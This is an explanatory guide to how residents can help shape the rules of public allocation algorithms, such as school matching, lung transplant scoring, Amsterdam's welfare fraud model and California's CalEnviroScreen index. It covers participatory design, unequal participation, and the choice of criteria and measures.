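# How residents can help set the rules of algorithms that allocate public resources

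## What an allocation tool decides, and where residents can influence it

Public bodies often have to allocate scarce resources, such as places at a popular school, subsidised homes, donor organs or a city's repair budget. An allocation tool is a computer procedure that applies rules to data to decide who receives such a resource, or in what order. Many public services cannot be allocated by price. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025), a survey of the economics of school assignment, points out that fees could in principle match demand for a popular school to the number of places, but that charging them would contradict the idea of free public education. Public bodies therefore need other rules for deciding who gets these services. The affected residents are the people whose access depends on those rules, and those who act for them, such as parents. How much they can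 change depends on how the tool works.

### From application to result

Most tools go through the same steps in the same order.

1. The tool checks eligibility, meaning who may apply at all. Many New York City schools, for instance, take only children who live or study in a particular district or borough.
2. It gathers data on each applicant, such as an address, a sibling's enrolment record or a blood test.
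3. It ranks the applicants, by priorities or by a composite score. A priority is a rule that ranks one category of applicant ahead of another, whatever else is true of them. A composite score adds up points on several criteria, a criterion being any feature that counts for or against an applicant.
4. It separates applicants who are still equal with a tie-break, often a lottery number.
5. It issues the result: an offer, a position in a queue or a refusal.

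New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions*, a page for parents, gives an example with 15 seats and 20 applicants. Ten applicants live or study in Brooklyn and form priority group 1. All ten get seats regardless of their lottery numbers. The other ten, from the rest of the city, compete for the remaining five seats by lottery number. The priority rule settled two thirds of the seats before the lottery began, though parents tend to worry about the lottery.

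A computer cannot read "need" directly, so at the data step designers pick a measure, a data item that stands in for the criterion, such as neighbourhood income. Records also have gaps. The United States ranks lung transplant candidates with a composite score. When a test result is missing, the calculation uses a default, according to the *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the organ system. For some items the default is a healthy person's value, and for others it is the least beneficial value. A patient whose clinic never sent a result is still ranked, but partly on a value that may not match their condition.

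### Priorities and deferred acceptance

School systems mostly rank by priorities. They then face a further problem, because children apply to several schools at once and a seat at one school depends on who takes a seat at another. The usual solution is deferred acceptance, a procedure that Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, set out in plain English with hardly a symbol. It runs like this, all inside the computer:

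1. Each family submits a list of schools in order of preference.
2. Every child applies to the first school on the list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected child applies to the next school on the list. That school compares the newcomers with the children it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others, who may include a child it was holding a round earlier.
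4. The rounds continue until no rejected child has a school left to try. Only then do provisional places become offers.

The delay in step 4 can change who gets which place. Che et al. give an example with four students and three schools, X (two seats), Y (one) and Z (one). Students 1 and 2 want X most. Students 3 and 4 want Y most and X next. Y ranks student 3 above student 4, while X ranks student 4 above everybody. Under Boston's former procedure, which made each round's places final, Y takes student 3, X takes students 1 and 2, and student 4 goes to Z even though X ranks that student first. Under deferred acceptance, student 4 applies to X in the second round, and X keeps students 4 and 1 and releases student 2. Student 2 then applies to Y, is rejected, and ends up at Z.

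Student 4 could have gained under the old Boston procedure by falsely listing X first. In a laboratory experiment that Che and colleagues cite, about 80% of subjects misreported their preferences under such rules. Deferred acceptance removes the incentive to misreport, so New York City Public Schools' *The Match* can tell parents to list programmes in their true order and add that "there is no better strategy". Gale and Shapley also proved that the outcome is stable, meaning that no child loses a place at a school they prefer to someone with lower priority there. No other stable outcome would give any applicant a school they like more.

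A drawback of stability is that two children can each be left with a seat the other would prefer, because swapping them would override a third child's priority. Every priority a district adds can block trades like this, so each one should have a good reason.

Deferred acceptance needs ranked lists from families and priorities from the school authority. Che and colleagues stress that these priorities need not be the schools' own preferences. They can express the school system's policy objectives, such as keeping siblings together, keeping walks to school short, and sometimes giving weight to test scores. Parents can use their lists to choose among schools, but not to object to the priorities. To change those, they have to take part in making public policy.

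Breaking ties also involves a policy choice. Many children have the same priority for a school, and a city can give each child one lottery number for all schools or a new number at each school. New York chose the single number. City data discussed by Che and colleagues show that more students get one of their top four choices with a single number, but this advantage does not extend to children who end up lower down their lists or with no place.

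### Two seats, four applicants

A hypothetical school with two seats and four applicants shows how much the rule matters. A has a sibling at the school and lives 3 miles away. B lives 0.4 miles away. C comes from a low-income household and lives 2 miles away. D lives 0.6 miles away.

| Rule | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling first, then distance | A, B | C, D |
| Distance alone | B, D | A, C |
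| Low income first, then sibling | C, A | B, D |

The facts are the same in every row, but each child gets a seat under at least one rule and misses out under another. D's parents could check every record under the first rule and find no mistake, because the rule itself keeps D out.

### Points scores

A priority is absolute. Under "sibling first", no difference in distance can lift B above A. A composite score allows criteria to trade against one another:

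Score = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂) + … + (wₙ × rₙ)

Each r is a rating of the applicant on one criterion, from 0 to 1. Each w is a weight that determines how much that criterion counts relative to the others.

A rule could give the same four children 30 points for a sibling, 30 for low income and up to 40 for living close, with the distance rating falling in a straight line from 1 at the school gate to 0 at 3 miles. C scores 43.3, B 34.7, D 32 and A 30, so C and B get in. If ten points move from distance to siblings, A and C both score 40, B drops to 26 and D to 24, and A gets B's seat. This small shift changes the outcome for two of the four families, so the method for setting weights deserves as much care as the list of criteria.

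The lung score works the same way with eight criteria. Expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one carry 23.6 points each, being under 18 at registration carries 18.9, and closeness to the donor hospital carries 15. Blood type, immune sensitivity, height and having once donated an organ carry 4.7 each. Among HRSA's invented example patients, a 16-year-old would live on average 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant, and a 69-year-old would live 200. The teenager scores 67.6 and the older patient, who is in much greater danger, scores 40.7. Nearly 19 of the 27 points between them come from the points for being under 18, a debatable choice that no medical test could have made.

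The ratings contain judgements too, so a debate about the weights alone covers only part of the rule. A patient expected to live 247 of the next 365 days would lose about 32% of the year, and a straight-line scale would give a rating of 32%. The formula in force uses a curve instead, so that differences count most among the sickest patients, and it gives this patient a rating of 7.6%.

Policymakers can also change weights quickly. In November 2025 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American organ policy, raised the weight on closeness to the donor in lung allocation from 10% to 15% as an emergency action. It cut the other weights in proportion, so children's points fell from 20 to 18.9. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) says the board acted because hospitals and organ agencies had increasingly allocated lungs outside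 the ranked order, and it hoped that shorter journeys would make the order easier to follow. The resolution required public comment within six months after the change took effect, so patients could comment only on weights that already applied to them. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

### Maps and plans

Some tools allocate resources to groups rather than comparing individual applicants. When a school district redraws its attendance boundaries, it assigns whole blocks to schools, and each child's address determines their school. Optimisation software searches possible maps for the one that does best on an objective, such as the shortest total journey, and discards any map that breaks a constraint.

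*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes a model in which users choose the objectives but three constraints always apply. No child's drive to school may increase by more than a fixed proportion, each school's enrollment must stay within a range, and areas that now connect to a school's zone must stay connected. Users can add more constraints. A constraint is like a priority, because the software can't violate it to gain something elsewhere. Objectives are more like weighted criteria, because the software will accept a slightly worse result on one for a large enough improvement on another.

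Residents can supply the numbers in such a model. *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools* (2023) surveyed 250 American public school parents about how many extra minutes of travel they would accept in return for a more diverse school. The researchers used the answers to cap the growth in travel time at 50%, which they considered conservative, and used a similar question about class size to cap growth in school size at 15%. The method is cheap and quick. But the parents came from an online survey panel, so a district that wanted to apply a 50% cap to its own families would do better to ask those families.

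Designers do not always treat a tool's goal as open to debate. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on allocation in healthcare, disaster relief, organ transplantation, homelessness and welfare. At least 60% of them optimised a whole plan instead of ranking individuals. Only around a third considered ethical issues in choosing the goal. The review did not cover schools, where the proportion may be different.

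### Where residents can act

| Part of the tool | What residents can supply or correct | What residents can help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Proof of address or status | Who may apply |
| Data | Missing or wrong records | Which measure stands for each criterion |
| Ranked lists | Their own order of choices | Which matching procedure the city uses |
| Priorities, weights and scales | Evidence of how a draft rule would affect them | Which criteria count, in what order and how much |
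| Objectives and constraints | The extra travel they would accept | What the plan aims at and what it may never do |
| Tie-break | Checks on the published lottery code | One lottery or several |
| Result | Appeals and requests for exceptions | The grounds for an appeal |

Actions in the middle column change one household's case. Those in the right-hand column change the rule for everyone.

Corrections can still matter a great deal. In 2023, American organ policy began requiring kidney transplant programmes to correct the waiting times of Black patients disadvantaged by a race-based equation. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a quasi-experimental study, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, that linked the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients. The programmes had to submit the corrections, so patients did not need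 to spot the errors themselves. However, corrections do not help a family in D's position, because its records are all accurate.

Residents have also spoken up about the procedure itself. When Boston was preparing to replace its old matching method, one parent told a public hearing in 2005 that the new system would remove "the little power that parents have to prioritize". The old method did give parents some influence, but it could also hurt families who ranked schools honestly, as economists pointed out.

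### Participatory design

The idea that people should help design the computer systems that govern them came out of Scandinavian workplaces. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to study new technology from the workers' side, which it did in a project from 1971 to 1973. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, describe how the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the union towards a national agreement that gave unions rights in the design and introduction of workplace technology. Swedish and Danish projects followed. The tradition calls for mutual learning, in which designers study how people work or live and those people learn what the technology could do, and for giving them a real share in decisions. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, list three reasons for participation that researchers had put forward by 1977: better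 knowledge to build on, realistic expectations with less resistance, and a democratic right to take part in decisions that affect one's work. They also judged that the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, which designed newspaper software with skilled graphical workers, served that group at the expense of women and unskilled men in the same trade. A school district that consults only its best-organised parents similarly risks serving them at the expense of other families.

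*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that most participatory efforts in AI come after developers have made the core design decisions. It also cites a review of recent projects in which most informed or consulted people and few gave them any control. In a school system, that would mean inviting parents to comment once the priorities are already in the software.

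## Deciding what is open to change and who takes part

Before the first meeting with residents, the public body that owns the allocation tool lists every decision that makes up the rule, how far each one can still change, and which body has the final say. Residents can then see whether they can affect the decision they care about before choosing to attend.

A decision is open if the residents' choice will become the rule, within limits the public body has stated. It is advisory if residents recommend and somebody else decides. It is closed if a law, a budget or a signed contract has already settled it. For each closed decision, the list should cite the law, budget line or contract, because officials could otherwise call a decision closed to avoid discussing it.

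### A sample list

An imaginary school district that is reviewing how it fills its popular schools might publish this:

| Decision | Status | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Number of seats at each school this year | Closed by budget | School board |
| Which children have a right to a place somewhere | Closed by law | State legislature |
| Whether software, staff or home address assigns the seats | Advisory | School board |
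| Choice of software supplier | Advisory until the district signs, then closed | School board |
| Which criteria count | Advisory | School board |
| Measure that stands for low income | Advisory | School board |
| Order of the sibling and distance priorities | Open | Residents' panel, by vote |
| One lottery number per child or one per school | Open | Residents' panel, by vote |
| Pausing the tool if it does harm | Open | Panel can pause, board can restart |

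Another district could sort the rows differently. An elected board may have no legal power to hand a decision to a panel. In that case the accurate label is "advisory", and the board would promise to publish its reasons whenever it departs from the panel's advice.

The choice in the supplier row can also settle the lottery row, probably without anyone noticing, if the contract is for software that supports only one kind of lottery. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in cities has to cover commissioning and procurement, as well as feedback after launch. The last row follows a suggestion in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which draws on a three-year collaboration with community organisations in Montréal. The paper treats participation as authority at defined points in a system's life, and allows for pausing, revising or retiring the system when people document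 harm.

### Whether to use a tool at all

Officials often leave this row off the list. Amsterdam asked the people affected this question, and its experience is the best-documented case of what can happen when a city does so.

Smart Check was a machine-learning model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. It was not strictly an allocation tool, because it screened claims for likely errors rather than ranking applicants for a limited number of benefits. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model scored each application on 15 features and sent any that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The tool's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, stresses that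 staff made every final decision. That was true, but an honest applicant might still have had to wait for payment during an investigation.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit claimants, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes three meetings that failed to persuade the members. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, gives its grounds:

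- Treating age and some other characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to catch so few irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and other variables, then continued the project. This addressed the part of the council's objection that they could turn into a design change. The council could only advise, so the rest of its objection was not binding.

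Two months later the team ran its first model and found that it wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. Developers adjusted the training data, and the gap largely closed. In a live pilot in 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications, bias reappeared in the other direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, though the city had built the tool to reduce them. According to the city, the model performed better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms. By both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

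This shows the claimants were right to worry about bias, but it does not fully settle whether they were right to want no tool. The city's tests found that its human caseworkers were also biased, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Stopping the pilot meant going back to those caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called "a decision to go back to the analog process". Anke van der Vliet, a council member, replied in effect that claimants had always said the old process discriminated.

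The row should therefore also list the alternative. A school district that refuses the software still has a shortage of seats. If 20 children want 15 seats, the district must still choose among them, perhaps by using a clerk or a map, and residents should compare those procedures with the software. Refusal was easier in welfare screening. Amsterdam could have investigated fewer people, or spent the money on staff to talk to them, as one city councillor suggested. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The debate continues in the Netherlands, where in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, 2026).

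### Ways of taking part

Each row that is not closed needs a way for people to take part, and the common formats differ considerably in what participants can decide through them.

| Format | What it can decide | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open survey | Nothing alone; it measures opinion on questions already written | Low | People who are online and already interested; the views of whoever wrote the questions |
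| Public meeting | Nothing alone; it brings out objections and facts that officials lack | Low for the organiser, high for those attending | People with free evenings, confident speakers, organised groups |
| Standing advisory committee | Detailed advice over years, including advice nobody asked for | Moderate | Established organisations; members who grow used to the officials |
| Randomly selected panel | A recommendation, or a binding choice if the authority agrees, on one defined question | High | People who accept the invitation and stay to the end |
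| Co-design workshop | Draft criteria, measures and explanations | High per person | People the designers already know; an assumption that the answer is a tool |
| Binding vote | A choice among finished options | High to organise, low per voter | Low turnout; the views of whoever wrote the options |

The imaginary district could sensibly start with public meetings to find out what is missing from the list. Workshops could then draft the criteria, and a randomly selected panel could decide whether the sibling or distance criterion comes first. A survey could help check whether the panel's decision would shock other residents.

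Randomly selected panels have been used for harder questions than school places. Garg (2025), in *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews*, notes that more than 25 countries have used them, including Mongolia for constitutional amendments. These panels do have the bias shown in the table, because some groups volunteer less and drop out more. Organisers can partly correct it by choosing a balanced group from the volunteers.

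A panel costs little compared with a failed tool, though the expense deters officials. Sloane, Moss and colleagues, whose critique of participation is discussed below, argue that taking part is work and that organisers should offer to pay for it. Researchers who interviewed parents about school choice gave them $30 for 30 to 50 minutes, which is a rough guide to rates. At that rate, paying 40 people for four six-hour days would cost between $35,000 and $58,000. Staff, childcare and rooms would add to that, but the total would probably still be well below what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check.

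Some proposals go further and give a committee a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) sketches a charter for a university veto committee with three researchers, two ethics or policy specialists, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five of the eight votes are enough to block a project, and the committee must publish its decisions. The two community representatives could block a project only if three of the other six members voted with them. A district that wants affected residents to be able to block a project on their own has to give them enough votes to do so.

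### Ranking schools as a way of taking part

School districts that use a matching procedure already collect a ranked list of schools from nearly every family. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use San Francisco's assignment system to argue that submitting such a list is a very narrow kind of participation. They say that a system built on ranked lists assumes that each family has fixed preferences over the schools on offer, that those preferences express everything relevant about its needs, and that combining all families' preferences produces what is best for the group.

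Their evidence goes against all three. San Francisco parents could rank any of 72 elementary schools, and many formed their views through tours, scattered websites and other parents. White, better-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly favoured a small set of schools. Families without a car could not realistically use schools that no bus route served. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, with protected access for local children, which parents could not express by ranking schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

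In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023) turned the argument into tests for any preference format, the form in which people have to state what they want. They interviewed 27 people in San Francisco and Oakland, mostly parents, and the rest staff who help families enrol.

**Expressiveness** is the range of needs that people can convey, and for whom. A ranking records that a family put one school above another but not why. So if few poor families apply to a strong school, the district may send them leaflets when the obstacle is getting there by bus.

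It takes some families much more effort than others to express their needs in the format the form requires. One single mother in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to apply and what to look for in a school. Parents who had less schooling or had arrived recently often did not know they could apply to several schools.

**Collectivism** is how far the format can serve shared goals, such as mixed classrooms. Several parents supported integration in principle, but the system's questions covered only their own child. One parent said it was hard to see why anyone should have to send a child to a badly resourced school if other parents would not.

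The sample is small, and the parents recruited in San Francisco were mostly middle-income or better off, though the researchers tried to correct for this in Oakland. The interviews therefore cannot show how common each problem is. They are good evidence that the problems exist, since a few cases are enough to show that a form leaves something out.

An economist could fairly reply that nobody designed ranked lists to settle public policy. Robertson and colleagues also found that many parents had used school choice to get into a school they preferred to the local one. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to a district that treats its ranked lists as proof that it has consulted people.

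Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weigh features of schools, such as distance or language programmes, and have a say in the order of the priorities. They also want public deliberation about what the system is for. These changes are hard to combine, because a format that lets people say more usually takes longer to fill in, and asking about collective goals makes it longer still. Robertson and colleagues accept this, and propose shorter menus of schools and one-to-one help from people whom families already trust. A district can run all three tests on its own survey or workshop by watching a handful of parents try to use it.

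### Unequal participation

The burden of taking part explains much of who participates. Garg collected evidence from three kinds of system that are free to use but still get more participation from people who are better off.

Participatory budgeting lets residents vote on which local projects to fund. Turnout is sometimes 5% or less. In New York, fewer than 100,000 of the almost 8 million residents over the age of 10 vote, which is under 2%. Some studies find gaps in participation by race, education and home ownership, while others find that it draws in disadvantaged groups. The evidence on who gets the money is also mixed.

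New York's 311 line receives over 3 million service requests a year. A neighbourhood with few requests might have fewer problems, or its residents might report fewer of them. To tell these apart, Garg and colleagues used duplicate reports of the same incident to estimate how long people took to report one. People in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and larger white populations reported problems at higher rates, so the city learns of those problems sooner. Requests for new street trees followed the same pattern from 2015 to 2024. After adjusting for population, the city received about 149 fewer requests from a postal area for each extra point on a heat vulnerability index.

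New York's school matching system covers over 800 high school programmes, and some families pay consultants to help them choose. Garg and colleagues compared the programmes students got with better ones, no further away, that would have admitted them had they applied. The gap between the two was almost twice as large for the most competitive Black and Hispanic students as for comparable Asian and white students.

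New York stopped taking requests for trees and began planting on a cycle that starts with the most heat-vulnerable neighbourhoods. Garg thinks cities can often keep taking requests and still remove most of the skew. The parks agency could decide how many trees each neighbourhood gets and let residents decide where they go. Feeding America, which distributes food to food banks through a kind of auction, lets small banks describe their needs to an employee who bids on their behalf. Leaflets and advertisements also help, though they reach only the people who read them.

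The general aim, which Garg calls the "best of both worlds," is to use what participants contribute and give everyone else a "sufficient" service. What counts as sufficient is a policy choice, so it belongs on the list of decisions. A school district, for example, would add a row for the place it offers a child whose parents never sent in a list of schools.

Most of these figures describe people using a system that already exists. Setting its rules takes more time and confidence, so the skew there could well be worse. Reserving panel seats by neighbourhood would at least stop one active area from outvoting the rest, and it would work better where each area is fairly uniform. Many areas are not, including Garg's own council district in Manhattan, which has both wealthy and poorer streets.

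### Participation as cover

A district could do all of this and still use it to defend a rule it had already chosen. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. One of their examples is city planning, where some cities require workshops before they approve a project. The workshops can become a performance, after which the experts build what they had planned.

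Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace participation back at least to the 1920s, when British administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate. They add that every invitation to participate excludes some people, typically the worst-off, and that participation run by private or parallel bodies cannot replace elected government.

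Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer an explanation of why this keeps happening even where officials mean well. Agencies have to document participation, so they record what fits their forms, such as attendance counts and coded comments, and leave out a demand not to deploy the system because it fits no category. The study draws on 22 public documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and an Oakland ordinance on police surveillance technology. In Detroit a fully documented process changed nothing, and Tawana Petty, who had organised against facial recognition there for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena chose the cases to illustrate their theory, so the study does not show how often this happens. It is also hard to tell from the study whether the forms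 are at fault or officials are unwilling to listen. But Amsterdam, which they did not study, fits the pattern closely, because the city removed the variables but did not answer the central objection.

Most of this is right, but without participation the same officials would hold the same power, with fewer written objections on record. Birhane and colleagues themselves want participation to grow, and they describe a case where participants had real control. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They then refused to give the data to companies, because they wanted any technology built from it to benefit Māori people first. Amsterdam's claimants gained less, but they did warn of the risk of discrimination in writing 20 months before an alderman stopped the project over it, although the pilot results seem to have influenced him more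 than their letter.

Supporters also argue that a fair process helps people accept decisions that go against them. In an experiment described in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants' willingness to abide by an outcome depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Some who could not see how the system had reached its result called it "rigged" or asked for tallies. These findings are a good reason to publish votes and reasons, but they do little to answer critics who fear that participation provides cover for a bad rule by making people content with it. Robertson and colleagues give the same warning about research on fair procedures, because it measures whether people feel that a process was fair.

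Satisfaction surveys therefore cannot show whether participation was real or only cover. A better check is to publish the draft rule before the process starts, compare it with the final one, and trace each change to whoever asked for it. An outsider can also ask whether anyone other than the sponsoring agency could have stopped the project. Oakland does best of the three American cases on this point because its ordinance gives the community a part in decisions to buy surveillance technology. But the ordinance's organisers saw at once that a clause on "exigent circumstances" could let the police get round it.

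According to *The Right to AI* (2025), repeated consultation with no visible result also wears participants out, so fewer of them respond to the next invitation. One easy precaution is a public log of every objection that doesn't fit any row on the list, with a written answer and the name of the official who gave it. In Amsterdam, a named official would have had to answer the claimants' main objection, that the city should not run the experiment at all.

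## Choosing the criteria and the data behind them

Once the list of open decisions is public, the organisers can start on the criteria with the residents who are taking part. The work has five steps:

1. Collect concerns in residents' own words, before showing them any list of criteria.
2. Group the concerns by the reason behind them.
3. Remove any criterion that the law forbids or that would entrench disadvantage, and publish the reason.
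4. Choose a measure for each criterion that remains.
5. Write a one-line definition that a clerk and a programmer would apply in the same way.

### Collecting and grouping concerns

Parents rarely express their needs as criteria. A mother says "I can't be at two school gates at three o'clock", and the organiser writes down "sibling at the school". The organiser should keep her words next to the label, because one label can cover several reasons. Two parents may both want distance to count, one because of a busy road and the other because she wants her daughter's classmates to live nearby. Walking routes would be a good measure for the first parent, but a neighbourhood zone would suit the second better.

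California has documented this stage in unusual detail. Its CalEnviroScreen index scores each census tract, a small statistical area, on pollution and how vulnerable its residents are. State agencies use the scores to direct environmental funds. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which maintains the index, prepared version 5.0 with eight community organisations on 12-month contracts. OEHHA's *Mapping Local Knowledge and Experiences* (2026) describes the joint work.

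At the start, three of the eight groups raised oil and gas sites, one asked for climate data and two mentioned heat waves. For each topic, staff then asked the groups what exactly they wanted, why it mattered, how it fitted the principles of environmental justice, and what might make it difficult. After that discussion, all eight supported including oil and gas sites, and seven supported including climate data. Ranking the concerns by the first count would probably have undervalued both.

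One of the groups, the Environmental Health Coalition, suggested separating the topics the team could finish for version 5.0 from those that needed more time or better data. Oil and gas wells went in the first category. California has over 200,000 wells, but they are not spread widely enough across the state to meet OEHHA's rules for a separate indicator, so OEHHA combined them with small polluting sites such as gas stations and auto body shops.

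Climate went into the outer part. Seven of the eight groups shared this concern, and postponing it is risky without a date for returning to it. In *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), OEHHA commits to start evaluating climate data in 2027. The underlying reason it gives for the delay is that the state defines the index as covering pollution and people's vulnerability to pollution, and climate hazards are neither. OEHHA says it may consider widening the definition. Organisers should look for such definitions early, since an old definition can exclude a concern before anyone discusses it.

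### Removing criteria in public

The imaginary school district might publish this record after its first meetings:

| What a parent said | Criterion | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't be at two school gates at three o'clock." | Sibling at the school | Kept |
| "My son would have to cross the highway." | Lives near the school | Kept, subject to a check on who qualifies |
| "Children from our church should stay together." | Religion | Removed: an American public school cannot rank children by religion |
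| "I went to this school and so did my mother." | Family history at the school | Removed: it favours families who already had access |
| "My daughter has epilepsy and the other school has no nurse." | Medical need | Moved out of the tool: staff will decide each case |

Other places might decide differently. Chile's law, for instance, gives former students a priority.

An agency's reasons should be specific enough for residents to dispute. When commenters asked OEHHA to count abandoned oil wells, it replied that it had found too little evidence of risk to communities from wells that owners had permanently sealed. Residents can see from that reply what kind of evidence to send. When others asked for different weights, OEHHA replied that major changes were "not feasible" for version 5.0, which gave them much less to respond to.

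It is harder to judge whether a criterion would entrench disadvantage, because a neutral-looking rule can favour families who are already better off. Valant and Walker (2024), in *Setting Priorities in School Choice Enrollment Systems*, tested this in New Orleans, where families rank schools across the city and a deferred acceptance algorithm places the children. They compared 2018–19 kindergarten applicants who had put the same school first. About 60% of white applicants got a place there. Black applicants were 8.6 percentage points less likely to get one, and children eligible for free school lunches were 5.6 points less likely than other children.

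The algorithm did not use race, and the gap came from the priorities. Among applicants to the same school, Black children were 32 percentage points less likely than white children to live in its priority zone and 9 points less likely to have a sibling there. When Valant and Walker reran the placements without the geographic priority, Black children's first-choice placements rose by 2%, white children's fell by 6%, and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant. Removing only the sibling priority left the gap largely unchanged.

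In grades 1 to 8, by contrast, Black applicants were 5.3 percentage points more likely than white applicants to get their first choice, largely because most schools gave top priority to children whose own school was closing, and Black children were more likely to be in that position. A priority for disadvantaged children also worked much better when it came before the sibling and geographic priorities than after them. A district should therefore check each criterion in the grade and at the place in the priority order where it will apply.

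Valant and Walker could observe race directly for only 67% of the kindergarten applicants and inferred most of the rest from their neighbourhoods. Their simulations also assume that families would have ranked the same schools under different rules. Neither limitation seems likely to reverse the main finding, which held when they used only the children whose race they knew. But fairer priorities would have left in place a larger gap in the schools families requested. White families' first choices had state ratings more than a full letter grade higher, on average, than Black families' first choices, for reasons that probably include transport and information as well as preference.

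A district that finds a similar pattern could keep distance as a criterion but rank low-income children first, or it could apply the distance priority to only some of the seats. Boston's experience, described below, shows how easily a partial priority can fail.

### Choosing a measure

The next task is to choose the measures. CalEnviroScreen already had an indicator for hazardous waste, but it counted large facilities only within one kilometre of where people lived. The community groups said this missed affected people. OEHHA reviewed the research with them and proposed extending the distance to four kilometres. Many more households then counted as living near a site, although the criterion itself had not changed.

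The effect of such choices depends on how the index combines them. According to Source Cooperative, a data-sharing site, version 5.0 has 14 indicators of pollution burden and nine of population characteristics, and the final score is

Score = pollution burden × population characteristics

with each part running from 0 to 10. A tract that scores 9 for pollution and 3 for population gets 27, and one that scores 6 and 5 gets 30. If the state added the two parts instead, the more polluted tract would lead by 12 to 11.

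Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, measured how much these choices matter. They recalculated version 4.0 with other reasonable health measures, scales and ways of combining the indicators. The state gives the top quarter of tracts "disadvantaged" status, which gives them access to earmarked funds. Under the alternatives, 16.1% of the 8,035 tracts, or about 1,300, could gain or lose that status. A tract at the cut-off could move by 44 percentile ranks.

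*Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates that the status roughly doubled a tract's funding and was worth $2.08 billion in total over four years.

Two examples from the 2023 version show who gains and loses:

- The index measured breathing problems by emergency-room visits for asthma. Some immigrant groups use emergency rooms less. When the researchers used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with large foreign-born populations qualified.
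- Adding cancer and kidney disease to the health indicators seems sensible, since both have links to pollution. But it would have taken the status away from tracts with large Black populations. Low birthweight, which affects Black infants disproportionately, would have counted for less among the extra indicators.

Residents who ask for "more health data" could easily end up with a result they did not want.

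The 16.1% figure is for version 4.0, while the funding estimate uses version 3.0 scores and spending from 2017 to 2021. OEHHA released version 5.0 on 1 July 2026, with new indicators for diabetes and small toxic sites, so the exact figures would probably be different now. But the basic model is the same because OEHHA postponed structural changes.

One remedy is to accept every area that qualifies under any of several reasonable versions. The state did part of this in 2022, when it let tracts keep the status they had held since 2017. Huynh and colleagues calculate that accepting two versions cut the instability by 40.7%, and that adding their own alternative as a third would have cut it by 71%. This suits a fund that can spread its money over more areas. It helps less at a school with 15 seats, because the extra children with priority still compete for the same seats.

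Residents can also find errors that statistical tests would miss. People in Bayview Hunters Point, a heavily polluted part of San Francisco, told OEHHA that the draft scores for their area looked too low. Staff found and corrected two errors: the draft had left out some diesel emissions, and a large producer of hazardous waste was missing because its address was wrong. Part of the fall in the score was real but misleading. The tract's population had doubled, and OEHHA thought wealthier people had probably moved into new housing, but longer-term residents were still breathing the same air. The map now carries a warning for areas where scores have changed sharply.

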